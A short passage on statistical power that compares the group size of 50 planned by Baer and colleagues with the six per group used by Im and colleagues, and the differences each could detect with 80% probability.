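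The groups would have to be much larger than those of Im and colleagues. Baer and colleagues planned for 50 people per group, which they calculated would give an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 8.6 points. With six people per group and the same assumptions, the difference would have to be about 25 points for the same chance of detecting it.
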